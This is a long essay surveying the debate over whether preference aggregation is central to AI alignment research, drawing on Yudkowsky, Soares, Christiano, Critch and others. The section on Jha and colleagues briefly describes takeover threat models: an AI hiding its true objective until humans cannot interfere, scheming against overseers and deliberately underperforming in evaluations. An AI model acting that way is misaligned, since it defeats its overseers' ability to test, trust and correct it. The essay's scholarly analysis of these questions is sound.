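# Is Preference Aggregation Central or Peripheral to AI Alignment Research?

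## What the two sides disagree about

AI alignment research aims to make artificial intelligence systems act as people want them to. This aim raises two questions. The technical question is how developers can get a system to pursue the objective they intend, reliably and in new situations, whatever that objective is. The target question is which objective the system should have, and whose preferences should count in choosing it.

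People want different things, so anyone who answers the target question with "whatever people want" must still explain how to turn many conflicting wants into one instruction. This step is called preference aggregation, which means combining the differing preferences or judgments of many people into one choice or objective. An aggregation rule is the exact procedure for doing this, such as a majority vote, a points count, or an average. Social choice theory is the mathematical study of these rules and of which desirable properties they can have together.

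The two sides disagree about how much of preference aggregation belongs in alignment research. One side thinks aggregation can wait because the technical question is the hard one, or at least the one to settle first. The other thinks it cannot wait, either because human survival depends on it or because developers are already deciding on everyone else's behalf. The two sides often misunderstand each other because they mean different things by "central" and "alignment", but they would still disagree if they defined both terms the same way.

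### A worked example

Companies that build chatbots pay people to compare a model's replies, then train the model towards the replies they prefer. Suppose a user asks for a satire of a religion, and a hundred raters rank three possible replies. Reply A is the satire as requested, B is a milder version, and C is a refusal. Forty raters put A first, B second and C last; 35 put C first, then B, then A; and 25 put B first, then C, then A. Which reply do the raters want?

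| Aggregation rule | How it counts | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | First places only | 40 | 25 | 35 | A |
| Borda count | Two points for a first place, one for a second | 80 | 125 | 95 | B |
| Instant runoff | Drop the reply with the fewest first places, pass its votes to those raters' next choice | 40 | dropped | 60 | C |

The raters and their opinions are the same in every row. Picking the reply that wins every head-to-head contest is one more aggregation rule, and someone has to prefer it to the others. It would select B, which would beat A by 60 votes to 40 and C by 65 to 35, and perhaps B is obviously the group's choice. Whichever rule is used, there must be a separate reason for letting these hundred people decide, since members of the religion in question might rank the replies quite differently.

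Suppose the developer settles on B and trains the model to write it. In tests, the model writes mild satire. After release, users ask about a less familiar faith or put the request in the middle of a film script, and the model sometimes refuses and sometimes writes something far harsher than A. Recounting the rankings would not fix this, because the developer already knew what it wanted. The technical question is how to get the model to do it. If the model did write B every time and in every setting, the developer would be fully satisfied, but the 40 raters who wanted A would still have the same complaint.

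### Direct and social alignment

*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes direct alignment from social alignment. A directly aligned system pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, regardless of the effects on third parties. A socially aligned system pursues goals consistent with those of society, taking into account everyone it affects. The two differ in whether they account for externalities, i.e., effects on people who neither agreed to them nor were compensated for them.

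They illustrate this with a man named Mark, who builds a recommendation model to maximise engagement on a social network and finds that it increases political polarisation. The kind of alignment failure depends on how Mark reacts. If he is dismayed, direct alignment has failed, because he stated his goal too narrowly and got a side effect he did not want. If he does not mind and carries on, the system has done what he asked, and the failure is one of social alignment.

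Direct and social alignment both involve the technical question and the target question, so the two distinctions only partly match. Korinek and Balwit divide direct alignment into determining the principal's goal, conveying it to the system, and getting the system to act on it correctly. Determining the goal is a small target question even when only one person is involved, because people are often unsure what they want. Social alignment also requires conveying and implementing a goal, but determining that goal is much harder because it has to come from many people.

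Mathematical results limit how a group's preferences can be aggregated. Condorcet observed in 1785 that, when a group votes by majority between pairs of options, it can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that the problem extends beyond majority voting. With three or more options, any rule that turns every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking, respects unanimous preferences, and compares any two options only by how people rank those two must copy one person's ranking.

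Korinek and Balwit respond with a weaker requirement. On their formal definition, a socially aligned system need only respect the comparisons on which there is general, or nearly general, agreement. Many comparisons meet that standard where lives are at stake. None do in the satire case, where the largest majority on any pair of replies is 65 to 35, so all three replies would count as socially aligned. They leave such conflicts to governance, which includes establishing what a society prefers when its members disagree. That division of labour seems right, but the developer still has to release a model that gives one of the three replies.

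The target question also has possible answers that don't involve aggregation. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad (2024) distinguish targets based on human preferences from targets supplied by a moral theory, such as benefiting all sentient beings. They think a target based on preferences would probably need a procedure for combining them, because human preferences vary. A moral theory might not require one, although people who disagree about morality would then have to agree on the theory. Dale and Saad add that the right target may depend on how much a system can do. Following its owner's preferences may be fine for a personal assistant that can significantly affect only its owner, but may not be for a system that can shape the whole future of humanity.

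### Four senses of "central"

Someone who calls preference aggregation central to alignment might mean any of the following:

- It is *logically prior*: other problems presuppose an answer to it.
- It comes *first in time*: researchers should work on it before they work on the rest.
- It is *most valuable at the margin*: one more unit of research effort would do more good here than elsewhere, given the effort that others already make.
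- It is *most deserving of public attention*: it is what citizens, journalists and legislators should mainly be arguing about.

None of these implies the others. Someone can consistently hold that the target is logically prior, because a system can't be aimed without a target, and that engineers should still start with the technical question. The same person can hold that parliaments should mostly debate the target, because that is the part on which people without technical training have as much standing as anyone.

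*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, makes the most quoted case against choosing an AI's objective first. Yudkowsky, who co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used "Friendliness" for the objective that a superintelligent AI should have. He wrote that defining Friendliness "is a life-or-death problem, but not *the* life-or-death problem". He thought a project could fail on this last step as easily as on the first, but he denied that it was the hardest part or the one to solve now. Without a technical solution, he argued, a would-be designer's intentions have no effect on what happens. He also considered the topic's appeal a hazard: "Arguing about Friendliness is easy, fun, and distracting."

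Twenty years later, Dale and Saad reported nearly the opposite distribution of effort, with a fast-growing research programme on the technical problem and relatively little attention to the normative one (their name for the target question). Both claims can be true, because Yudkowsky was describing what people like to argue about and Dale and Saad were describing what researchers study. Still, the change bears on the value of additional work, since the easier gains may remain when few people work on a problem. But additional work on a neglected problem can also achieve nothing, and someone who accepts Yudkowsky's reasoning would say this is true of the normative problem until the technical one is solved.

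### What "alignment" refers to

The two sides disagree partly about what "the alignment problem" means. Peli Grietzer (2024), in an essay for the AI Objectives Institute that drew on internal writings by Tushita Jha, listed six problems that some people call by that name. They include preventing a takeover by AI agents, making systems good at the tasks that users specify, getting advanced agents to learn what humans value, and making sure that AI leads to good long-term outcomes for society. Grietzer argued that treating any one of the six as central takes for granted a theory of how they relate, how hard each one is and how much each matters.

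In their International Conference on Machine Learning paper *Position*, Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) reduce the various meanings of "alignment" to three, sorted by what is being aligned and to what.

A system has *task reliability* if it does what its developers or users want. Aligning it means making its locally measurable behaviour match the developer's intention. In the satire example, if the developer trained a model to write B and it refuses, the model is misaligned in this sense.

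In terms of *social judiciousness*, an AI system is misaligned if its outputs in real use create, perpetuate or worsen undesirable trends in society. This standard comes from outside the developer, so a model that writes B flawlessly could still fail, for instance if it mocks some faiths but protects others. Jha and colleagues also include here the worry that large companies instil values from the top down when a more democratic process could have decided them.

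*Takeover avoidance* is about future systems far more capable than today's. Such a system is misaligned if it optimises for undesirable effects in the real world, and people with this concern fear that it would have reason to hide its real objective until humans could no longer interfere. They want to know whether a model that writes B during testing does so because it has the objective its makers intended or because B gets it through the test. They have no particular interest in which satire wins.

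Preference aggregation is most obviously relevant to social judiciousness, but it fits that category imperfectly. Jha and colleagues define that ideal by harms to avoid, and they note that "collective alignment", the strand of work closest to aggregation, is arguably distinct because it describes a positive target. So a researcher who combines the views of thousands of people into a set of instructions for a chatbot may fall outside all three meanings. This helps explain why such a researcher and a specialist in takeover risk disagree about whether they work in the same field.

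Giving each meaning its own name and letting researchers pursue them separately would help only up to a point. Jha and colleagues argue that progress on one of the three ideals can set back another. Their main example is hallucination, a model's tendency to state falsehoods with confidence. Reducing it would please someone worried about misinformation, but someone worried about takeover may object. The same work could produce a more competent system that better understands its own situation, which would make it better able to scheme against its overseers or deliberately underperform in evaluations. Jha and colleagues' argument is conceptual, and they list how often such conflicts arise in practice, which is unknown, as a question for future research.

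They also deny that the dispute is purely about values. They argue that almost nobody wants an AI takeover, so researchers who prefer another ideal must find a takeover implausible, which is a disagreement about facts. The conclusion seems right, but the argument overlooks other reasons for working on something else. A researcher might find a takeover quite plausible but think that enough people are already working to prevent it, or that some other problem is most likely to lead to catastrophe.

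Even if everyone accepted Andrew Critch's definitions, they would still disagree about what to work on. In his 2020 post *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, Critch uses "alignment" narrowly, to mean getting a system to do (or try to do) what some person or institution wants. His main concern is what he calls existential safety, which means preventing AI from causing human extinction or harm of comparable moral weight. Both positions are compatible with Yudkowsky's. Yet Critch thinks that progress on alignment in this sense, which usually concerns one person and one system, is inadequate for existential safety. He rates computational social choice (the study of aggregation rules as algorithms) at 7 out of 10 for helpfulness, and preference learning at 1.

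### How the two questions came apart

The split predates current AI systems. In 2004, Yudkowsky divided the work into three parts: keeping a goal stable in a system that modifies itself, choosing "something nice to do with the AI", and designing a framework for specifying goals that does not accidentally wipe out the human species. He called the framework "the hard part". His examples were AIs that learn the wrong thing from a reasonable-looking lesson, such as one that trains on making humans smile and ends up filling the solar system with tiny smiley faces. A mailing-list post from January 2005, *Technical definitions of FAI* (Friendly AI), divided the work into four parts. The fourth reads, in full, "Intend something good", while the other three concern proofs, specifications and the translation of human intentions into a form that a machine will preserve.

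Most of the 2004 essay is about the target, even though it warns against arguing over it. Yudkowsky proposed that an AI act on humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, meaning roughly what people would agree in wanting if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. This is a form of preference aggregation that considers how strong and clear preferences are, as well as how many people hold them. He suggested that a strong and clear preference of 10% of humanity might counter a weak and confused preference of 60%. He said he wrote the proposal down because he had a duty to describe what he planned to do if the harder problems were ever solved.

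Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) introduced a wider audience to the distinction between getting values into an AI and choosing which values to put there. Bostrom first imagines a programmer who already has a human value in mind, such as happiness, and is looking for a utility function (a formula that scores outcomes) to express it. The only difficulty at this stage is getting that value into the machine. He discusses which values to choose only afterwards. According to the investor Ian Hogarth's summary of this later part, in *My notes on Superintelligence by Bostrom*, humanity is probably still under some grave moral misconceptions, so writing down a moral framework directly is risky, which makes indirect methods such as coherent extrapolated volition appealing. A year later, Yudkowsky's *The Value Loading Problem* (2015) argued that it makes little difference whether nice or bad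 people build the first advanced AI if even the nice ones do not know how to build a nice AI.

Earlier writers in this tradition had mostly treated the target of alignment as a question about what is good. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Iason Gabriel, 2020) gave equal weight to the question of who decides. Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, separated a technical part of alignment from a normative part, much as his predecessors had. But he doubted what he called the "simple thesis", that one could solve the technical part first and load in any values later, because he thought the two parts interact. He also argued that the central task for theorists is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection, rather than to discover the true morality and encode it. This argument reflects a concern with legitimacy, meaning who has the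 right to make such decisions and how they can avoid imposing their views on others.

Four positions have emerged from these exchanges. The first is that nobody yet knows how to put any objective into a very powerful system, so the choice among objectives does not affect the outcome. The second, which is milder, is that aggregation is a real problem but can wait until researchers can build systems that try to do what their user or operator wants (intent alignment). The third, held by Critch and others, is that humanity will not survive advanced AI without workable rules for many people and many systems, and that researchers need to develop these rules in advance. The fourth, held by those who share Gabriel's concern with who decides, is that the choice of target already distributes power among people, however well the technical work is going.

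## The view that no objective can yet be put into a system

In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. "It" is artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. One of their answers to readers' questions on the book's website, *Aligned to whom?*, discusses whose values such a system should have. They call this a thorny problem that they would love to have. They think the question is moot for now, and that asking it does harm. Someone could accept either argument and reject the other.

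### The mootness argument

The first argument runs as follows:

1. Nobody can put a chosen goal robustly into a very capable AI.
2. So the choice of goal does not affect the outcome.
3. The outcome is terrible by nearly everyone's values.

They conclude that disagreement about which goal would be best does not matter at present.

The book's thesis, quoted in *IABIED Book Review*, covers a superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques", so a new technique could make premise 1 false. Some people also reject the premise as it stands. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* argues that an AI takeover is plausible but far from certain, and Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) criticise the book's evidence. Even someone who accepts premise 1 can question the later steps of the argument.

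The first two premises are strictly enough, because if the choice of goal makes no difference, that is true whether the outcome is good or bad. Premise 3 explains why people who disagree about religion or politics can still agree on what to do, since hardly any of them want all life on Earth to end. Yudkowsky and Soares add that people only have to agree not to build a superintelligence now, even if they disagree about whether humanity should ever build one.

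Soares had made the same point three years earlier. In *Don’t leave your fingerprints on the future* (2022), he wrote that alignment researchers were still trying to work out how to point an advanced AI "at anything". A month earlier, the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller had asked, in *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?* (2022), how a system could align with people whose interests conflict. One commenter compared this question to arguing about where a rocket should go before anyone knows whether it will explode on the launch pad. Miller answered that people who invent rockets should argue about the destination, especially if most of humanity would enjoy seeing them rain fire on its enemies. The commenter replied that the destination doesn't matter if rockets meant for the galaxy fall on our own cities.

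Miller seems to have in mind a rocket that goes where its owners send it, while the commenter seems to be thinking of one that doesn't. So they disagree about premise 2, but neither argues for his position.

### Does the choice of goal really make no difference?

Premise 2 does not follow from premise 1 alone. Developers who can't *robustly* put a goal into a system might still succeed occasionally or in part.

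To illustrate the first possibility, suppose that extinction scores 0, a future that serves a small clique scores 50, and a future that takes everyone into account scores 100. Developers have a 2% chance of getting their chosen goal into the system, and otherwise everyone dies. (A critic of the book attributes to Yudkowsky a probability of takeover above 98%, which would put the chance of success below 2%.) Choosing the inclusive goal over the clique's goal then adds 1 point of expected value, which is 2% of the 50-point difference. Doubling the chance of success to 4% adds 2 points under the inclusive goal and 1 point under the clique's.

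The numbers are invented, but they show that the choice makes no difference only if the chance of success is zero. If the chance is any higher, Yudkowsky and Soares have an argument about priorities. It may be a very good one, but it depends on how much work each improvement would take, which premises 1 to 3 don't specify.

The second possibility is partial success, where a system ends up with something close to the intended goal. *An even deeper atheism* (Carlsmith, 2024) describes Yudkowsky's reply to this under the name "fragility of value". Human values have many parts, and Yudkowsky thinks losing just one could make the future worthless. If a powerful AI had every human value except a dislike of boredom, it might fill the future with a single optimal experience, repeated forever. On this view, giving a system almost the right goal is about as bad as failing completely, so premise 2 still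 holds.

Carlsmith is not persuaded by the fragility argument, because it sets no lower limit on how different two sets of values must be before one becomes worthless by the standards of the other, and people's values differ too. Some of his friends would be content with endlessly repeated bliss, or with happy lives inside a simulation. If value is as fragile as Yudkowsky suggests, their ideal future might be worthless to him. One could reply that these people would all agree after enough reflection, but Carlsmith calls this a convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has yet defended.

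So the fragility reply rescues premise 2, but if tiny differences in values ruin everything, a great deal will depend on whose values go in once anyone can put them in. If tiny differences don't ruin everything, a partly successful attempt could turn out better or worse depending on what the developers were trying to do, and premise 2 is false. The first option still lets Yudkowsky and Soares say "not yet", but it is much harder to reconcile with the idea that the target question will be easy when its time comes.

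Premise 2 is also in tension with Yudkowsky's own advice on what to build first. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, his later account of the target he favours, warns that this target is far too hard for a first attempt and that the first advanced AI should instead carry out some limited task. But if some goals are easier to put into a system than others, the choice of goal can determine whether anyone survives the attempt. A defender could reply that this choice is part of the technical question, because it concerns the type of goal and not whose preferences count. That seems mostly right, although someone still has to choose the task.

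### Weaker systems that people can steer

The mootness argument is about superintelligence. It doesn't apply to systems that their makers can steer reasonably well, such as a chatbot that writes satire, and these systems may change the world before a superintelligence exists.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, accepts premise 1 but still considers the target question. He told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that nobody currently decides what values the most powerful AIs will have, because alignment is unsolved. He also described a future in which one to five companies each run a million copies of their one to three smartest AIs, so that about ten minds decide almost everything. He said that whoever controls these AIs would not need other humans.

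A commenter replying to Miller offers the defence that it is fine for near-term systems to serve whoever bought them, such as a city that wants an AI to run its traffic lights or an army that wants one to control tanks. The commenter worries instead about a system that a research lab builds without needing a buyer, because the lab expects it to have a huge impact on the future.

This is convincing for traffic lights but less so for tanks. One of Miller's examples is an AI that advises a platoon near a few hundred enemy soldiers and a few thousand civilians, and he worries more generally that powerful AI could worsen existing conflicts between groups. If systems like these helped determine which government controls the leading AI project, or whether rival states trusted each other enough to sign a ban, then the choice of whom they serve would affect whether anyone builds a superintelligence.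 This is speculative, but premise 2 requires that it not happen, and Yudkowsky and Soares give no reason to think it won't.

### The racing argument

Their second argument is that asking whose values a superintelligence should serve suggests that it will serve somebody, and that whoever builds it first will get to choose. A leader who believes this has a strong reason to build it first. But they write that "ASI is a suicide button, and not a genie in a lamp," because nobody can choose its objective and the winner would die along with everyone else.

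They therefore advise world leaders to separate the urgent question of whether to rush ahead and build a superintelligence from the question of what to do with one if somebody found a way to build it safely. They call the second question a trap, and they advise leaders who feel they must discuss it anyway to avoid any proposal that would give others a reason to race or to break a future treaty.

Carlsmith reports a blunter version, that people who ask "aligned with whom?" are fighting over a poisoned banana. He grants that the question is divisive and might spur a race, and that people should sometimes put differences aside to face a common threat. He asks it anyway because he wants to know whether the argument against an AI's values also applies to other people's. This leads him to see alignment less as a problem of values and more as one of the balance of power. People have never shared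 a single set of goals, and they live together partly because many kinds of checks stop any one person from becoming dictator.

Asking whose values a superintelligence should have might encourage a race to build one, but neither Carlsmith nor Yudkowsky and Soares offer evidence for this beyond its plausibility. If Hibbard (2005) was right, governments would want a superintelligence even if researchers kept quiet about whose values it should have. His *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* predicted that if a small group (SIAI, as MIRI was then known) came close to building real AI, the US government would take over the project and threaten the staff with prison if they continued or publicised their work. He said the same had happened to George Davida, a computer scientist who tried to patent an encryption device in 1977.

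The question that worries proponents of the racing argument could do real damage only among people who are undecided about premise 1. Leaders who accept the premise know that there is no prize, so the question shouldn't tempt them, and leaders who reject it already think there is one. The undecided may be numerous and important, but they could be told both that nobody can aim a superintelligence today and that nobody should get to aim one alone.

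### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky and Soares's answer to the target question is still coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which Yudkowsky proposed in 2004. CEV combines what people *would* want rather than what they now say they want.

Yudkowsky explained the idea with a man called Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, when the diamond is in box B. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is for box A but his volition is for box B, which he would choose if he knew more. In a harder case, Fred plans to kill a man named Steve. He gives as his reason that Steve hurts people, but his real motive is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Extrapolating Fred towards the person he wishes to be removes the plan from his volition.

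The AI would do this for everyone, act where the results agree, and should mostly leave things alone where they don't. The Arbital article gives the example of an AI that finds near-universal agreement against being turned into paperclips but none about pizza toppings. It should prevent people from being turned into paperclips and let them eat what they like. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that the AI could find shared principles for handling the deepest moral disagreements. They say the aim is only to solve enough problems to make a catastrophe unlikely.

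In 2004 Yudkowsky suggested that it should take less agreement to stop something than to bring it about. Later in the same essay, he instead treated this and his other rules for weighing people's wishes as features of a society that humanity might choose. He worried that building a requirement to compromise into an AI would make it too hard for people to move to better rules. He wanted the AI to start with instructions to do little more than ask humanity what its permanent instructions should be.

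#### Why all living humans?

People disagree about whose volitions the AI should extrapolate. Yudkowsky and Soares recommend those of all living humans. They call this the obvious point on which people who disagree about everything else could settle, though they don't claim it is ideal.

The Arbital article explains why it would count the wishes of all living humans but not those of animals, aliens or the dead. Animals might have extrapolated wishes that nobody would want fulfilled, and if humans would care about animals on reflection, human volitions will protect them anyway. Much the same applies to aliens and the dead. The living can decide to give a vote to someone who has died, such as the physicist Leo Szilard, and the dead can't object to being left out. Small children and uncontacted tribes can't do anything about the project either, but they are included because leaving them out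 would be unkind, their relatives might object, and "everyone alive" is a simpler boundary.

Several of these reasons are about who could withdraw support from the project, not who matters morally. This makes sense if the purpose is to stop people fighting over the AI. This approach mainly secures sociological legitimacy, which means that those subject to a power believe it is rightful.

#### How ready is this answer?

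Although CEV is held in reserve, it is not finished. The Arbital article had pointed to Nick Bostrom's "parliamentary model", in which delegates bargain and can use their limited influence on the decisions they care about most. In the original version, if bargaining fails, a randomly chosen participant becomes dictator. In 2023 Yudkowsky added a note accepting an objection from Thomas Cederborg. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everybody else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If the other 99% would all choose the same heaven, the expected value of failed bargaining for them is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01. That is worse for them than getting nothing, so the 1% can demand the entire future in return for a deal.

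Here a detail of the aggregation rule determines whether the future is good or horrifying. Yudkowsky concluded that anyone who could miss this flaw, potentially including himself, is not reliably smart enough to implement CEV, and that humans at their present level of intelligence probably shouldn't try. Someone else might conclude that more people should study such rules, and sooner.

Soares was more relaxed in 2022. He thought the builders of the first advanced AI should hand the future over to some fair process without imposing their own morals on it, and that finding such a process didn't seem very tricky. One commenter objected that no procedure for extrapolating and combining values is neutral, because every choice favours some values over others. A defender of Soares replied that people would probably converge on questions such as whether slavery is wrong, and that where they didn't,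 the universe has room for them to live in different ways. This seems to answer a slightly different worry, since the commenter was asking which procedure to use, not whether people would agree under one. Yudkowsky had conceded the commenter's point in 2004, when he wrote that handing the decision to humanity "is still a decision".

### Could agreeing early slow a race?

Yudkowsky said in 2004 that one motive for CEV was to avoid giving people a reason to fight over the AI's initial instructions. The Arbital article illustrates this with two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron. Neither wants an AI with the other's figure built in, but both might accept one that works out the answer from evidence. Similarly, rivals could agree now on CEV as the target for an AI that somebody else will build later, and set up checks to hold the builders to it. The article adds that such agreement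 is easier while nobody knows what the AI's answer will be.

That seems to be a reason to discuss the target question early, and *Time to Think About ASI Constitutions* argues for doing so. Yudkowsky, who proposed CEV, and Soares now call the topic a distraction. They expect endless arguments over CEV's principles and implementation, and they don't want those arguments to derail a treaty. They write that "nothing should be packaged with the survival of humanity except the survival of humanity." They say they mention CEV only to show that they are not avoiding the question and to reassure readers who fear that no workable answer exists.

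Whether early agreement would help depends on whom it is meant to influence. A promise to share control adds nothing for a leader who already believes that a superintelligence would kill everyone. It could matter to a leader who thinks that a superintelligence would bring real gains and fears that a rival will take them all. But that leader would have to believe the promise, and if premise 1 is true, nobody can yet keep it. Rivals would also need some way to check which goal had been put into the system.

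Aggregation raises a further difficulty. A commenter on the Arbital article pointed out that giving every living person equal weight would massively reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator, which seems an unpromising way to prevent conflict. If the aim is to stop people racing, the natural rule is to give each of them enough influence that they have no reason to break the agreement. A state with 5% of the world's population and an even chance of winning the race would probably want far more than 5% of the influence. So the fairest division may differ from the one most likely to keep the peace, and the promise of shared control can't stop the race until somebody chooses between them.

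These points suggest that the racing argument applies to only some ways of raising the target question, but they don't refute it. Yudkowsky and Soares partly accept that the argument is limited in this way, since they say that CEV itself would not encourage a race.

### What follows if the argument is right

Yudkowsky and Soares now conclude from the mootness argument that there should be an international ban on building superintelligence, though the argument could also naturally be read as a case for putting more effort into the technical question.

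The same premise has supported different plans over the years, each of which put a different priority ahead of the question of what objective to give an AI. In 2004 Yudkowsky wanted to solve the technical problem before anyone else built something dangerous, and he dismissed political arguments as one of the distractions that people must ignore to save the species. By 2022 Soares thought that a small group would probably have to use an early advanced AI to stop everyone else from destroying the world, and only then take time to decide about the future. Both now address world leaders directly.

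This matters for anyone who cites them in favour of technical research. The claim that choosing a goal is pointless until someone can install one doesn't imply that more research would make installing one possible in time. A person could accept all three premises, think the technical problem hopeless on any realistic schedule, and put no resources into either question. But a ban needs political agreement among states that want different things, and Hibbard doubted as early as 2005 that anyone could win the argument for one, because he expected voters to gain too much from increasingly intelligent systems to give them up.

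## The view that aggregation can be left until later

Someone can reject most of what Yudkowsky and Soares say about the technical question and still want to postpone the target question. If developers have a fair chance of building AI systems that try to do as they are told, the choice of objective does affect the outcome. But if such systems leave people in charge, people can keep settling their disagreements much as they do now, with better help, while alignment researchers continue the technical work.

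Much of this view comes from Paul Christiano, who ran OpenAI's language model alignment team before moving to the Alignment Research Center. In a podcast interview with Daniel Filan (2021), he guessed that the failure to align AI makes the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation, after allowing for the chance that researchers succeed. He thought the worst possible alignment failure would lose nearly all of the future's value. He roughly shares Yudkowsky's opinion of how bad failure would be, but he is far more hopeful about avoiding it.

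### Intent alignment

In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), Christiano wrote that an AI system A is aligned with an operator H if A "is trying to do what H ...". He later called this intent alignment. He compared A to a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to help H. The assistant may misunderstand an instruction or fail to foresee a side effect and still be aligned, because the definition concerns motives rather than knowledge or ability. If A buys apples because it thinks H likes them, when H prefers oranges, A is mistaken but still aligned.

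Christiano treated moral mistakes the same way. An aligned system would try to work out the right thing to do but might fail, as a person might. He accepted that a broader definition would be defensible but disliked it because it would include many subproblems that he thought were much less urgent and probably needed totally different techniques.

Only the claim about urgency supports leaving aggregation until later, because two problems can need different techniques and specialists while being equally urgent. The 2018 post states that the other subproblems are less urgent but doesn't argue for it, so the case for waiting needs support from another source.

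The definition also places no restriction on H, who could be a pensioner, a company or a dictator. Two developers could agree completely on how to build an intent-aligned system and then supply it to opposite sides in a war. H is left unrestricted deliberately, to isolate the part of the problem that is the same for every operator.

The separation is less clear when H is a group. Christiano wrote that "what H wants" is an even more problematic phrase than "trying", and that clarifying it is part of the alignment problem. A group whose majority preferences form a cycle may not want any one thing. Groups usually get round this by voting on a resolution, which a system could then follow, but resolutions leave gaps. Suppose a company's board votes 5 to 4 to close a factory and asks an AI system to handle the closure, without specifying how much to spend on retraining the staff. The five directors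 who voted for closure may disagree about the amount, and the other four may care about it most.

Christiano's aligned assistant would decide whether to ask H a question based on how important the question is, how confident it is of the answer and how annoying H would find the interruption. If H is a board, asking may mean holding another vote. So the more a group delegates, the more often its system must either interrupt the group or guess how its members' wishes would combine. This limit is perhaps modest, since human executives who answer to boards already work under it.

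### Christiano's two default routes

The missing argument for waiting appears in the comments on Critch's 2020 post. Critch had distinguished single/single alignment, which concerns one person and one AI system, from the problems that arise with many people and many systems. Christiano replied that anyone who solved the first would have two "default" ways to approach the second:

- Developers could use the same techniques to make AI serve an organisation. People already know how to form firms and governments, and these organisations would use AI.
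- AI systems that each represent one person's interests could deal with one another in existing institutions, such as markets and democracies.

On either route, most of the aggregation happens outside the AI. A legislature turns voters' wishes into a law and an AI system helps carry it out, or two people's AI systems bid against each other and the market sets a price. AI researchers don't have to invent an aggregation rule, because societies already have several, but those rules favour some people over others. An election gives voters roughly equal weight, while a market gives more weight to people with more money. Relying on existing institutions therefore means accepting their weights, at least to begin with.

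Vanessa Kosoy, another commenter on Critch's post, thought the most natural way to benefit everyone would be a "direct democracy" AI that collects and aggregates everyone's input. She saw problems with imitating this through systems built for single users. If there were only a few powerful systems, anyone who hijacked the interface would have enormous power. People would also have to aggregate preferences "manually" to decide what to tell the systems, and powerful optimisation might then amplify any fault in their method.

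Christiano considered Kosoy's proposal an unlikely way to reach a good outcome. He thought that even if a state controlled AI systems aligned with it, replacing the state with an aggregation procedure run by the AI would probably be undesirable. Kosoy's point about amplified faults also seems to count against her own proposal, because a powerful system would amplify a fault in a built-in aggregation rule too, and people might find the rule harder to amend than a law.

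Christiano also questioned whether research on aggregation would stop a minority from using aligned AI to take absolute power, which was one of Kosoy's worries, since a group that already had the power might have no reason to use the researchers' techniques. Kosoy granted that politicians would have to implement any solution, but she pointed to Critch's argument that research can help by giving regulators workable proposals. Research could help in this way, but only if regulators acted before the minority took power.

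Two other people on the thread gave reasons to value technical work regardless of how good existing institutions are. The commenter Nisan suggested that some methods for serving several people might require single/single alignment. For example, an AI system might help two people draw up a contract within a policy written by a third, but developers would first need to know how to build a system that does what a person wants. Rohin Shah expected most public demands on AI developers to take the form "make your systems satisfy property P", where P is something vague such as fairness. Whatever P is, developers will need ways to train a system to satisfy it and to keep satisfying it in new situations.

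These points show that *implementing* a collective choice depends on technical progress, but not that people must wait for that progress before working out how to make the choice. Nisan thought both kinds of work would need special effort, because the free market might not deliver either.

### Would aligned assistants make society safer?

Critch replied to Christiano in a later comment that "turning up the volume" on everyone's individual agency doesn't automatically make society healthier or better able to survive, and might speed up its destruction. He thinks an AI system must fit into society as well as serve its user. To do so, it needs a suitable structure as well as a suitable objective, so that people can see what it is doing and recognise it as beneficial and fair. Otherwise, he expects people to fight over these things, adding to political instability and competitive pressure.

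AI assistants can cause an outcome that none of their users wanted, even without any failure of intent alignment. For example, fifty fishing captains who share one stretch of sea might each ask an AI assistant to find more fish. If all fifty assistants do exactly as they are told, the stock could collapse ten years sooner than it would have without them.

Christiano could reply that the captains should ask the same assistants to help them agree on a quota. He had already told Critch that aligned AI may help people negotiate and draft agreements. But if the assistants are much better at finding fish than at brokering deals, the fish may run out before the captains agree. Christiano allows for this in his list of priorities, where he described making AI better at tasks that help guide society, relative to its other abilities, as one of the most important kinds of research other than alignment.

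Critch also considered whether a very well aligned system might make itself more compatible with society, since its user would benefit. He preferred building compatible systems from the start to hoping that this would happen. The fishing case supports him up to a point. If one captain's assistant fishes less while the others carry on, that captain loses income and the stock barely benefits, so aligning each assistant more closely with its captain won't produce a quota. But the quota could come from outside the software, through a fisheries law and an inspector.

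In his comments on Critch's post, Christiano agreed that many important problems would remain even if people could align AI, and that the legal system might not be up to its new task. He called improving the relevant institutions in anticipation of AI "one of the most important things to do for making the world better". But he thought this work mostly wouldn't look like AI research. It also didn't seem to him much like computational social choice, which Critch had rated highly, and he doubted that computer scientists were the best people to do it.

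So when Christiano says that something can wait, he means that alignment researchers don't need to work on it yet. He wants other people to start working on institutions now. This position is weaker, and much easier to defend, than the claim that society can ignore conflicts between people until the technical work is finished.

Sammy Martin, also commenting under Critch's post, thought it was too early to say whether AI requires the same institutional improvements as good government in general. Martin suggested that studying AI agents in social dilemmas might reveal that they tend to coordinate in some damaging way, which a particular new regulation could prevent. Christiano agreed that it would be premature to rule this out. He said he wasn't recommending that everyone rely on alignment, and was trying to understand why Critch saw such a large gap in importance between the fields.

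The remaining disagreement is partly about who should do the work. A specialist in regulation probably knows more than a computer scientist about how companies capture their regulators, but may not foresee how ten thousand copies of one model would behave in an auction. Martin seems to have had this kind of behavior in mind.

### Following instructions first

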